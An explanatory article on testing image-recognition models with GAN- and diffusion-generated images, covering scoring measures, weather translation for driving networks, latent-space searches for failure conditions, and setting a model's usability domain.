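# Testing image-recognition models with generative adversarial networks and establishing the conditions in which they can be used

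## What generated test images are for

An image-recognition model is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs information about it, such as the name of an object or the position of a car. Before anyone relies on such a model, its developers test it, usually on hand-labelled photographs kept out of the training data. Since the late 2010s, engineers have also tested models on artificial images. Many of these came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that train against each other until one makes convincing pictures. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, have since replaced GANs for much of this work. Engineers use both kinds of generated image to find the conditions in which a recognition model works, so that people use it only in those conditions.

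### What an average score hides

Suppose a car detector for a vehicle that will drive by day and by night is tested on 10,000 street photographs, each showing one car. Of these, 9,700 were taken in daytime, 285 at night on lit streets and 15 at night on unlit streets. The detector finds the car in 98% of the daytime photographs, 270 of the lit night ones and 3 of the unlit ones. Its overall score is 97.8%, and its score for night alone is 91%. Neither score shows that the detector missed four in five cars on unlit streets, and 15 photographs are too few to estimate that miss rate reliably.

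The detector is invented, but the problem is common. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, point out that the usual performance figures are global statistics, which are useful for ranking models in a benchmark but give little help in finding the kind of input on which a particular model fails. Scoring the model separately for each condition would help, but this requires enough photographs of each one, and Le Coz and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily gather all the good and bad conditions into one data set. Heavy rain is rare in many places, and photographing the effects of camera damage could mean deliberately damaging cameras for months.

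The developers of the car detector need to find a failure mode, which is a kind of input that they can describe ("cars on streets without lamps") and that the model gets wrong repeatedly rather than just once.

### Four tasks and one measure of overlap

Recognition models perform several tasks. In classification, the model gives one label to a whole image, such as the digit handwritten on a form. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and names it, as the car detector does. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. In state estimation, it estimates quantities in a physical situation, such as a taxiing aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline.

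Scoring a classifier is simple, since each answer is right or wrong, and a state estimate has an error in metres or degrees. Segmentation is harder to score because a model can get a car partly right. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU). Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, write it for cars as

$$IoU_{car} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

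where TP (true positives) counts the pixels that are car both in the prediction and in reality, FP (false positives) counts those that the model wrongly marked as car, and FN (false negatives) counts the car pixels that it missed.

Suppose a photograph has a million pixels and a car covers 1,100 of them. The model marks 900 pixels as car, and 800 of those are correct. That gives 800 true positives, 100 false positives and 300 false negatives, so the IoU is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. The share of correct pixels is 99.96%. A model that marked no pixels as car would have an IoU of zero but still get 99.89% of the pixels right, so the share of correct pixels is unreliable for small objects.

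The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average IoU over all classes. If road scores 0.95, building 0.85 and car 0.67, the mIoU is 0.82. For detection, testers compute the same ratio on boxes and count a car as found when the ratio passes a threshold, often 0.5.

### How a GAN makes an image

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, dates it to 2014 and repeats a common analogy: one network is an art forger and the other an art expert. The forger is the generator, $G$. It receives a list of random numbers, $z$, and turns them into an image, $G(z)$. The expert is the discriminator, $D$. It receives an image and puts out a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real one from the training data. Training repeats four steps:

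1. The generator turns a batch of random lists into images.
2. The discriminator scores these images, and also a batch of real photographs.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that its scores for real photographs go up and its scores for generated images go down.
4. The program then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's scores for generated images go up.

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, give the objective behind these steps in its usual form:

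$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over real images $x$ in the first term and over random lists $z$ in the second. The first term is high when real images score near 1, and the second is high when generated ones score near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.9, about −0.21. If the generated images become so realistic that the discriminator gives every image 0.5, the sum falls to 2 log 0.5, about −1.39.

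That second case is the ideal outcome of the game. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the generator and discriminator are unrestricted, they reach equilibrium when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half. With actual neural networks, the usual mathematical conditions for reaching this equilibrium do not hold, and engineers rely on practical tricks.

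Mode collapse is a training failure that matters a lot to testers. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a generator learning only part of the variety in its training images. For example, a generator that has collapsed onto lit streets will make good night photographs but never one of a dark street. Because each picture looks good, an inspector who checks them one by one will not notice that dark streets are missing.

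The latent space is the space of all possible lists $z$. It is much smaller than the space of images. In Mirza and Osindero's digit experiment, for example, 100 random numbers and a label determined an image of 784 pixels. Moving from one point to another changes the picture, and in a well-ordered latent space, moving in a given direction changes one visible attribute, such as hairstyle or glasses in a generator of faces. StyleGAN2, the GAN that Le Coz and colleagues used, has three latent spaces, some better ordered than others. Searching a latent space for failures is practical because a random point in it usually gives something like a photograph, whereas pixels set at random almost always give static.

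A plain GAN leaves the subject of the picture to chance, but conditional generation lets developers choose it. Mirza and Osindero fed an extra input $y$, such as the label "3", to both networks, so that the objective contains $D(x|y)$ and $G(z|y)$ in place of $D(x)$ and $G(z)$. The discriminator can then give a low score to a realistic 7 that is labelled "3". Developers of the car detector could do the same with the label "night, no street lamps" if they had enough such photographs to train on, but fifteen are almost certainly too few.

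### Turning one image into another

In image-to-image translation, the generator turns an existing picture into a different kind of picture of the same scene. It can turn a day street into a night street, or a map of pixel classes (a label map) into a photograph. This is very attractive for testing because, if the cars stay where they were, the hand-drawn boxes from the day photograph still apply to the night version.

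In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained their method, pix2pix, on pairs of inputs and the exact outputs they should produce. The discriminator receives the input and output together. In an experiment with street scenes, a discriminator given only the output checked only whether the picture looked real, and the generator made nearly the same street whatever label map it received. Isola and colleagues measured the effect by applying a segmentation network, trained on real photographs, to the generated images. The network recovered the intended class for 22% of pixels when the discriminator received only the output, 57% when it received both input and output, and 66% when training also included a penalty on the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true photograph. On real photographs, the network identified the correct class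 for 80% of pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* (2017) extended pix2pix to larger and more lifelike images, under the name Pix2PixHD.

This way of judging generated images assumes that the recognition model is sound, but a tester is using the images to find out whether it is. When a model does badly on a generated image of a street, the model may be weak or the image may be badly made, and the score alone doesn't show which.

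Paired photographs are also hard to get, since a photographer would need the same street with the same cars in the same places at noon and at midnight. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduces CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections of photographs, such as day streets and night streets. It trains one generator, $G$, to translate day to night and another, $F$, to translate night to day. In addition to the two adversarial objectives, it penalizes the difference between a day photograph $x$ and $F(G(x))$, and does the same in the other direction, so that an image translated there and back should match the original. Without this penalty, $G$ could turn a day street into an unrelated night street, as long as its outputs as a whole resembled the night photographs.

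The penalty helps preserve an image's content but does not guarantee it. Zhu and colleagues found that when CycleGAN turned photographs into label maps, it sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building. The round-trip check cannot detect a consistent swap, because the second generator can reverse it. They also report that the method often succeeds at changing colour and texture but had little success at changing shape. Converting day to night mostly changes colour and texture, which is encouraging, but the generator must also add headlights and their reflections.

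Diffusion models achieve similar results by learning to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds noise to real images over many steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, it starts from noise and works backwards. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion steer this process with a written prompt. One component encodes the text, another uses the encoding to refine a noisy latent vector, and a third decodes the result into a full-size picture. A tester can therefore request a specific scene, such as "a grey car parked on an unlit street at night". A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt, and high values reduce variety and sometimes quality. Maryam and colleagues say that diffusion models train more steadily than GANs and suffer less mode collapse, and found that they made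 up to 80% more usable test images on the harder photographic data sets.

### Pixel changes, filters and generators

Testers had ways to alter photographs before generators came along, and these are still cheaper.

In a pixel perturbation, a program adds a pattern to an existing photograph to change the model's answer. Ideally, the pattern is too faint for a person to notice. It can alter any pixel but doesn't change the scene, so it can't produce a dark street if none of the original photographs shows one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary function, because the patterns rarely occur in the world unless the camera malfunctions or somebody adds them.

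A fixed filter, such as blur, added noise or lower brightness, applies the same formula to every photograph. The tester can control the severity exactly and repeat the test on any model. But the filter doesn't take the content of the scene into account. When it darkens a daytime street, the sky, road and cars all dim together, the noon shadows remain, and no headlights come on. Filters of this kind also can't change the shape of an object, a limit that Le Coz and colleagues note in ImageNet-C, a well-known set of such corruptions.

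Generators can vary shape, lighting, weather and layout, several at once if needed, and Riccio and Tonella observe that the results can lie quite far from any image in the original data. However, the tester gives up some control, because a step in the latent space that should only dim the lamps may also move the car. A generator's range also depends on its own training images, so a GAN trained without images of dark streets is a poor source of them.

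### Knowing the right answer

Testing an image-recognition model requires knowing the correct label for each image, but newly generated images have not been labelled. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The common solution is to change a labelled photograph slightly and assume that the label still holds. Another is to start with the labels and generate an image from them. Attaoui and colleagues do this with a driving simulator, which supplies a label map of an artificial street. Pix2PixHD turns the map into a realistic image, and the map provides the correct labels. Both solutions assume that the generated image matches its labels. People can check this, but checking requires much of the labour that generation was supposed to save.

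The assumption that a generated image keeps its expected label fails often enough to matter. Riccio and Tonella examined five test generators on three classification tasks, using two automated checkers and 220 human assessors. The automated checkers classed 84% of the generated images as valid and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. An image counted as valid if a person could confidently give it some label from the task, even if it was not the expected one. A handwritten 9 that has changed into a clear 4 is therefore valid, but a classifier that correctly reads it as a 4 is marked wrong. Riccio and Tonella found that images did not always keep their expected labels, so 84% is a rough upper bound on the share a tester can use.

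Generated test images need separate checks for *label validity*, which means that the image still shows what its label describes, and *realism*, which means that it resembles what the camera would record in the stated condition. An image can have one without the other. For example, a translator might turn a daytime street into a realistic night scene but lose a parked car in the shadow of a wall. If the label still includes the car, the detector is wrongly marked as having missed it. The translator might instead keep the car but light it as if by a street lamp on a street that has none. The label would still be correct, but the detector could pass a test that it would fail outdoors. The second error is more dangerous because people tend to investigate failures but not passes.

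Automated checks can catch some bad images. The two that Riccio and Tonella studied rely on a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The checks reject any image that the network rebuilds poorly, assuming that it is unlike the training data. But testers often want images unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella note that the checks had trouble with some simple images that differed from the original data set and that people still accepted.

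### The usability domain

After testing, somebody has to write down where the model may be used. The *usability domain* is the set of checkable conditions in which there is evidence that the model performs as well as the task requires. It differs from the training distribution, which is the mix of images the model learned from, and from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. Aviation and road transport have their own rules for the ODD.

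Suppose the car detector must find at least nine out of ten cars. Its developers trained it partly on night images and intend it for use in ordinary streets and tunnels at any hour.

| Condition | In the training images? | In the ODD? | In the usability domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street by day | Yes, most of them | Yes | Yes |
| Lit street at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Street without lamps at night | A few | Yes | No, it misses most cars |
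| Lit road tunnel | None | Yes | Yes, it passed tests there |
| Snow | None | No | No, nobody has tested it |

The third row can mislead people. The designers meant the detector for dark streets, and its training included some, but neither fact makes it work there. The tunnel is the reverse case, because the detector never trained on tunnels but passed its tests in them. Snow is excluded for lack of evidence, although the detector might work well in it.

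"Lit street" is also too vague to check. The developers would have to replace it with a condition that can be checked with an instrument or a map, such as a minimum light level at the road surface. To find that level, they need to know how the detector behaves as the light fades, but they have 285 photographs from one side of the boundary and 15 from the other. They could send out a crew to take photographs at night for a few months, or they could first generate images of the missing streets and then send the crew to photograph real places that resemble the generated ones where the detector failed.

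## Changing the weather in road images

Heavy snow and rain are hard to photograph on demand, so engineers began generating images of them for driving tests early on. In *DeepRoad* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN to turn sunny road footage into snowy or rainy footage. They then compared the steering angles that three driving networks predicted for each frame before and after the change.

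Tian (2017) had made similar comparisons in *DeepTest*, using filters for blur, fog and rain. Zhang and colleagues objected that the fog was a dimmed image mixed with a smoke effect and that the rain was lines drawn over a sharp, dry scene, so a failure might be due to the unrealistic image rather than the network.

In another early project, Yu and Li tested a stop-sign detector, using CycleGAN to imitate images recorded at high temperature (*Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*). On a reference set of 164,000 such images from a physical model, the detector's false-positive rate was 5.5 in 10,000. On only 2,000 of them, the measured rate was zero. Adding 162,000 CycleGAN images to the 2,000 raised it to 3.7 in 10,000, which was much closer to the reference rate but still a third too low.

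### A relation in place of a label

Yu and Li knew where the stop signs were, so they could check whether their detector was right. A steering network's output is harder to check because a driver can take the same bend at slightly different steering angles.

*Metamorphic testing* replaces the missing answer with a known relation between two outputs. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that sin(−0.7) must equal −sin(0.7), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. The rule for driving is that a change of weather should leave the steering angle about the same:

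$$|f(x) - f(\tau(x))| \le \epsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's steering angle for a frame $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the same frame in the new weather, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. DeepRoad counts the frames that break this rule and calls them inconsistencies.

Suppose a network steers 4° to the right on a sunny frame and 17° to the right on its snowy version. The difference is 13°, which counts as an inconsistency if the tolerance is 10° but not if it is 20°. If the network steered 9° to the left in the snow, the difference would also be 13°, even though the car would be turning the other way.

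A network can also pass the test when it is wrong about both the original and the altered image. *MarMot* (2023), which applies metamorphic relations to cars in operation, warns that satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead would never be inconsistent.

### One snowy drive, three networks

DeepRoad's image translator, UNIT, learns from unpaired collections of images, as CycleGAN does. For each kind of weather, it has an encoder, which compresses an image into a point in a latent space, and a generator, which turns a point back into an image. The encoders share a latent space, so the same street should map to the same point in sun and in snow. To make a snowy frame, UNIT encodes a sunny one with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator. It is trained with CycleGAN's objectives plus a reward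 for rebuilding images accurately.

The sunny footage was 20,826 frames of highway driving released by Udacity, an online-course company that ran a self-driving contest. The snow came from 1,000 frames of a 29-minute YouTube video of a morning drive in Greenville, North Carolina. The rain came from 1,000 frames of a 69-minute video posted as relaxing background sound. Zhang and colleagues manually removed frames showing moving wipers. The test therefore covers only snow filmed by one camera on one morning, and rain without moving wipers in view.

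The three networks came from Udacity's contest. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and passes it to a network that has no memory. Chauffeur uses the previous 100 frames. Rwightman's design is not public. The table gives the number of frames on which the steering angle changed by more than each tolerance.

| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
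| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

If these counts are out of all 20,826 frames, snow changed Autumn's angle by more than 10° on 56% of them and Rwightman's on 1.6%. Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, so a model's contest rank was a poor guide to how steady its angle stayed in generated weather.

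Autumn's results in rain are odd, because every frame that changed its steering angle by more than 10° changed it by more than 40°. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly in general because it doesn't use driving history. The translator, UNIT, may also contribute to these results. It translates each frame separately, so the generated rain could flicker from one frame to the next. Autumn's optical flow would register that flicker as motion, which might not happen with real rain.

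### When a different angle is not a fault

An inconsistency is evidence against the network only if the correct angle stayed the same and the new frame still shows the same road.

The correct steering angle may change with the weather. On a snow-covered road, a careful driver might follow the tracks of the cars ahead rather than the hidden lane line. The correct speed depends even more clearly on conditions. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses relations under which a car should slow down when day turns to night or sun to rain, so an unchanged speed counts as a fault. *AutoMT* (2025) derives its relations from traffic rules, and three experts in metamorphic testing rated how well each relation matched its rule.

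The GAN may also change the road in the picture. In a longer version of *DeepRoad*, presented at a software-engineering conference later in 2018, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot control what the GAN keeps and that trees or cars may go missing. They also point out that lane markings disappear on snowy roads. If the network steers badly after the generator removes a marking, DeepRoad counts an inconsistency whether or not real weather would have hidden the marking. The developers have found a real limit on the network's use if the generator covered the marking as real snow would, but they have learned nothing about the network if the generator erased one that would have stayed visible in rain.

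Even a real steering error on one frame may not matter. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) argues that testers should instead check whether a series of inaccurate angles makes the car crash or leave the road. A car might recover from a 15° error that lasts a tenth of a second, but a steady 5° error could take it off the road even though that error passes at every tolerance in the table. DeepRoad can't distinguish these cases because it works on recorded frames, so the network's steering doesn't affect the next frame.

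### Searching for the worst version of the weather

UNIT makes only one snowy version of each sunny frame, but snow can be light or heavy and can fall by day or by night. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents TACTIC, a tool that searches among such variations. Its translator, MUNIT, splits an image into a content code, which holds the layout of the street, and a style code, which holds weather features such as light, clouds and the amount of rain. A tester can combine one style code with the content of every frame to give the whole test set the same weather.

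TACTIC searches for harmful style codes in four steps:

1. It picks a random style code, applies it to all the test frames and computes a score.
2. It changes the code slightly, applies the new code and computes the score again.
3. It keeps whichever code has the higher score and returns to step 2.
4. After 100 attempts in a row without improvement, it saves the code and starts a new search, until it has four codes.

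The score of a style code $s$ is

$$F(s) = F_c(s) + \frac{F_d(s)}{F_d(s)+1}$$

where $F_d$ is the average change in steering angle over all frames. The fraction keeps this part of the score below 1. $F_c$ rewards variety. It measures how many new ranges of activity the images produce in the network's neurons, as a share of the ranges that earlier images had not reached. Without it, the search might keep finding the same type of error. Finding one code took about 15 hours.

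Li and colleagues compared the four codes with four random ones on 5,614 Udacity frames, which gave 22,456 images for each method and kind of weather. These are the shares that moved the angle of one steering network, Dave-orig, by more than 10°, averaged over ten runs:

| Generated weather | Random style codes | Codes found by TACTIC |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| Rain | 6.6% | 43.6% |
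| Night | 13.2% | 83.2% |
| Snow by day | 16.1% | 59.9% |
| Snow at night | 32.6% | 93.0% |

Larger errors also became much more common. In snow at night, 54% of TACTIC's images changed the angle by more than 40°, compared with 0.3% for random codes.

The sunshine row is a useful control because the Udacity footage was already sunny. With random codes, generated rain caused barely more inconsistencies than generated sunshine, so much of the effect of random "rain" may come from the translation itself or from differences between the Udacity and YouTube cameras. The gap is far wider for the codes that TACTIC found, so something in the rain images does disrupt the network's predictions. The cause could still be an error in the images, since the search rewards any code that changes the steering angle, including one that erases the lane markings.

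Li and colleagues also asked 34 people to compare generated images with real ones. In 44% of the pairs with a TACTIC image, they could not tell the two apart, about the same as DeepRoad's 41%. This is evidence that the images look realistic, but the participants did not judge whether the road still bent the same way.

A style code is also hard to turn into a rule for drivers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one code can mix light, rain and clouds in ways that are difficult to interpret. Developers can use TACTIC to find examples of rain in which their network steers differently, but not to determine the rainfall rate, in millimetres an hour, above which the network shouldn't be used.

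### Turning away unfamiliar images

The conference version of *DeepRoad* added a check that rejects images too unlike the training data, so that the system can ask a human to drive. This was an early attempt to set bounds on a model's use. The check uses VGGNet, a general image-recognition network, to extract features of each image's content and texture. It reduces these features to three numbers, treats them as coordinates, and averages the image's distances to the nearest 100 of 600 randomly chosen training images. If the average exceeds a threshold, the check rejects the image.

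Zhang and colleagues tested the check on real frames rather than generated ones. With the threshold at 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. A system that handed control back to the driver on a fifth of sunny frames would be almost useless, but a higher threshold would let more snowy images through. The sunny frames also came from Udacity, like the training images, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube, so the check may have been responding partly to differences in camera or road.

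More importantly, the check is meant to mark the edge of the training distribution, not of the usability domain, and it takes no account of how well the driving network performs. It would reject the same frames for Autumn and Rwightman, although generated snow changed Autumn's steering angle by more than 10° about 35 times as often as Rwightman's.

### The same test with a diffusion model

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion XL, a version of Stable Diffusion. (This is a different Zhang from DeepRoad's.) A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings, here a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The researchers used recordings from Stocco and Calzana, who had driven simulated cars through changing light, rain, snow and fog and logged every collision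 and departure from the road. A tester can therefore check whether an accident followed an inconsistency.

Their program edits each frame by slightly changing the background, adding snow or narrowing the lane, while trying to keep the lane's direction the same. If the steering angle, smoothed over several frames, then changes too much, the program predicts an accident. They set the strength of the edits to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A low setting helps preserve the lane but also limits how much snow can appear.

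Snow worked best, giving a warning in 141 of 196 short stretches of driving before an accident and a false alarm in 72 of 480 normal stretches. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique compared this with Stocco and Calzana's re-implementation of DeepRoad's input check and with Stocco and Calzana's own SelfOracle monitor, which learns to rebuild images of normal driving and gives a warning when it rebuilds new ones badly.

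They report that 66% of their warnings were correct, against 37% for the best versions of SelfOracle. But the figures are not comparable, because SelfOracle's test included thousands of normal stretches, which gave it far more chances for false alarms. The rates below, all for the DAVE-2 steering network, don't depend on the number of stretches. The SelfOracle rows are for one version of the monitor at two alarm thresholds.

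| Method | Accidents predicted | False alarms in normal stretches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRoad's input check | 22.5% | 6.4% |
| SelfOracle, strict threshold | 54.6% | 5.8% |
| SelfOracle, looser threshold | 76.0% | 13.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, snow | 71.9% | 15.0% |

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique included only the strict version of SelfOracle in their comparison. With the looser threshold, which Stocco and Calzana had already published, the older monitor predicted more accidents with a lower false-alarm rate, and did so without generating any new weather.

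## Finding the directions in which a digit classifier fails

A tester who finds a harmful style code with TACTIC still doesn't know which weather feature made it harmful. Le Coz and colleagues at the French research institute IRT SystemX and the aerospace laboratory ONERA wanted a generator in which each number controls one visible attribute, so they could change the numbers one at a time and see which attributes make a classifier fail. They aimed to find measurable or verifiable failure conditions, and tried the method on handwritten digits.

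### Three latent spaces

StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into an image in stages, and this gives it three latent spaces. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give their sizes for a version that makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

- $\mathcal{Z}$ has 512 dimensions and holds the random numbers that go in.
- $\mathcal{W}$ also has 512 dimensions. A small network converts each point in $\mathcal{Z}$ into a point in $\mathcal{W}$.
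- $\mathcal{S}$, the style space, has 9,088 dimensions. Each layer of the generator computes its own style numbers from the point in $\mathcal{W}$.

The generator starts every image from the same small grid of numbers and enlarges it layer by layer. Each layer has many channels, which carry different visual patterns, and each style number adjusts one channel.

Style numbers are weighted sums of the numbers in $\mathcal{W}$, plus a constant, which is why $\mathcal{S}$ separates attributes better. Suppose that one style number controls the thickness of a pen stroke and another controls noise, and that the generator computes them as

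$$\text{thickness} = 2w_1 + w_2, \qquad \text{noise} = w_1 - w_2$$

Raising $w_1$ by 1 thickens the stroke but also adds noise. To change thickness alone, a tester working in $\mathcal{W}$ would have to find the right combination, which here is raising $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally. In $\mathcal{S}$, the tester only has to change the thickness number.

Wu and colleagues measured this separation on 500,000 generated faces. They used existing classifiers to score attributes such as grey hair and smiling, then calculated the degree to which each dimension tracked only one attribute. Out of a maximum of 1, $\mathcal{Z}$ scored 0.31, $\mathcal{W}$ 0.54 and $\mathcal{S}$ 0.75. The original StyleGAN paper, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), had reported that images change more evenly along a path through $\mathcal{W}$ than through $\mathcal{Z}$.

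For the digits, Le Coz and colleagues reduced each space to a two-dimensional map that places similar points together. In $\mathcal{Z}$, the images that the classifier got right were mixed with those it got wrong. The two groups were better separated in $\mathcal{W}$ and best separated in $\mathcal{S}$, even though the generator was trained without the classifier.

### From gradients to corner cases

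The method starts with a style vector $s$ whose correct digit, $y$, is known. The generator turns it into an image, $G(s)$, and the classifier gives each of the ten digits a score, with the ten scores adding up to 1. The score for the correct digit is $C_y(G(s))$. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate an image from a style vector and run the classifier on it.
2. For each style dimension $j$, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the correct digit's score would change if only that style number increased.
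3. Average the gradients over many images and rank the dimensions by the size of the average.
4. Take the average style vector for one digit and change a single high-ranking dimension, in the direction that lowers the score.
5. Stop when the correct digit's score has fallen to 0.50.

For $N$ images, the average in step 3 is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, C_{y_n}(G(s_n))}{\partial s_j}$$

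If $g_j$ is −0.2 for one dimension and 0.01 for another, raising the first by 0.1 lowers the correct digit's score by about 0.02, while raising the second by 0.1 barely changes it. The tester would rank the first dimension higher and increase its value.

An average can hide a harmful dimension. If raising a style number lowers the score on half the images and raises it by the same amount on the other half, the two effects cancel and the dimension ranks near the bottom. Le Coz and colleagues also ranked the dimensions separately for each digit, which helps when the effect differs between digits.

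Le Coz and colleagues call the final image a corner case, meaning the image with the smallest degradation that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The 0.50 threshold can stop the search slightly early, because a classifier that gives 0.50 to 3, 0.30 to 8 and 0.20 to 5 still answers 3. The degradation is also the smallest only along that one dimension, and changing several dimensions together might produce an error sooner. The researchers expect such combinations to reveal new corner cases.

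### The digits and the generator's FID

Le Coz and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They left half of the images clean. They blurred the other half and then added noise, choosing the severity of each at random from three levels, so that most digits stayed readable. A simple classifier trained on this mixture classified 97% of the test images correctly. They also trained StyleGAN2 on the corrupted data.

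To judge the generator, they used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. A program passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and records the features it computes in a late layer. It summarizes the real images by the mean $m_r$ and covariance $C_r$ of these features, does the same for the generated images, and computes

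$$FID = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, the FID is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 on real images, and 5.5 and 1.5 on generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries are identical.

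Le Coz and colleagues compared 50,000 generated digits with all 60,000 training images and got an FID of 1.63, which they take as a sign of high quality. Because the training images included noise and blur, a generator that made only clean digits would have scored worse.

However, the features may be a poor fit for digits. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) argues that they can leave out anything that doesn't help to recognise the object classes in the network's training photographs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) acknowledges that they are not tailored to handwritten digits, but its conclusions stayed the same in experiments that used features from a network trained on MNIST.

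A good FID also doesn't show that images are fit for a particular purpose. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) compared 24 models that generate images of the retina and found that rankings by FID and similar measures did not match how useful the images were in later tasks. FID doesn't use labels, so a generator that drew perfect digits but swapped 4s and 9s could still score well. The FID of 1.63 was also measured on images made from ordinary random inputs. The corner cases come from pushing one style number until the classifier fails, so they may be much less realistic.

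### What the top ten directions changed

Le Coz and colleagues moved one generated digit along each of the ten highest-ranked dimensions. They then interpreted the dimensions by looking at the results.

| Rank of the dimension | Visible change |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | More noise |
| 4, 5, 10 | Deformed shape |
| 6, 7, 8 | Partial occlusion |
| 9 | Lower intensity |

They also compared the style numbers of images that the classifier got right and wrong. The two groups had different distributions on the top three dimensions but looked the same on three random dimensions, so the ranking finds attributes that matter across many images.

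Noise was a known cause of errors because the researchers had added it themselves, so its place at the top of the list is a good check on the method. The changes of shape are more informative because filters can't produce them. Blur is not on the list, even though every corrupted image was blurred. One possible reason is that blur and noise always appeared together in the training images, so a dimension that adds noise may also add blur.

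The corner cases differed from digit to digit. For 4, they came from noise or a deformed structure. For 3, the image tended to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5. Riccio and Tonella found the same label problem in other test generators. If a 3 has become a clear 8, a classifier that reads it as an 8 has not shown a fault.

The generator receives the digit label at the start, together with the random numbers in $\mathcal{Z}$, so the image may no longer match its label after someone edits the style numbers directly. Ten digits and ten directions give 100 final images, and a person can look through them in a few minutes and discard those that have become another digit. Checking thousands of street scenes this way would be much harder.

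### Accuracy and latent distance

Le Coz and colleagues then measured accuracy across whole populations of generated images. They plotted it against each image's distance in the style space from the centre of the correctly classified images. They did this for two classifiers, one trained on the corrupted mixture and the other only on clean digits.

Accuracy fell with distance for both classifiers, and faster for the one trained on clean digits. This was expected, so it is more useful as support for the distance measure than as a finding about the classifiers. Separate curves for each digit showed that 3 and 9 were harder to recognise than 0 and 7. The curve for all digits together started lower than those for single digits, because one centre can't suit ten different shapes. Each curve has its own centre and chosen dimensions, so the same distance can correspond to different amounts of damage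 for a 3 and a 0.

The researchers used the curves to compare robustness, but a developer could also use one to set a limit of use. Suppose a classifier must get 95% of digits right, and tests on 10,000 images give these invented results:

| Distance from the centre | Images | Accuracy in this band | Accuracy from 0 to the end of this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5,000 | 99% | 99.0% |
| 5–10 | 3,000 | 97% | 98.3% |
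| 10–15 | 1,000 | 92% | 97.6% |
| 15–20 | 1,000 | 81% | 95.9% |

The developer should set the limit at 10, because accuracy within a band drops below 95% beyond that distance. A limit based on the running average in the last column would let every image through, including those in a band where the classifier gets one in five wrong. A program would then compute the distance of each incoming image and send any image beyond 10 to a person.

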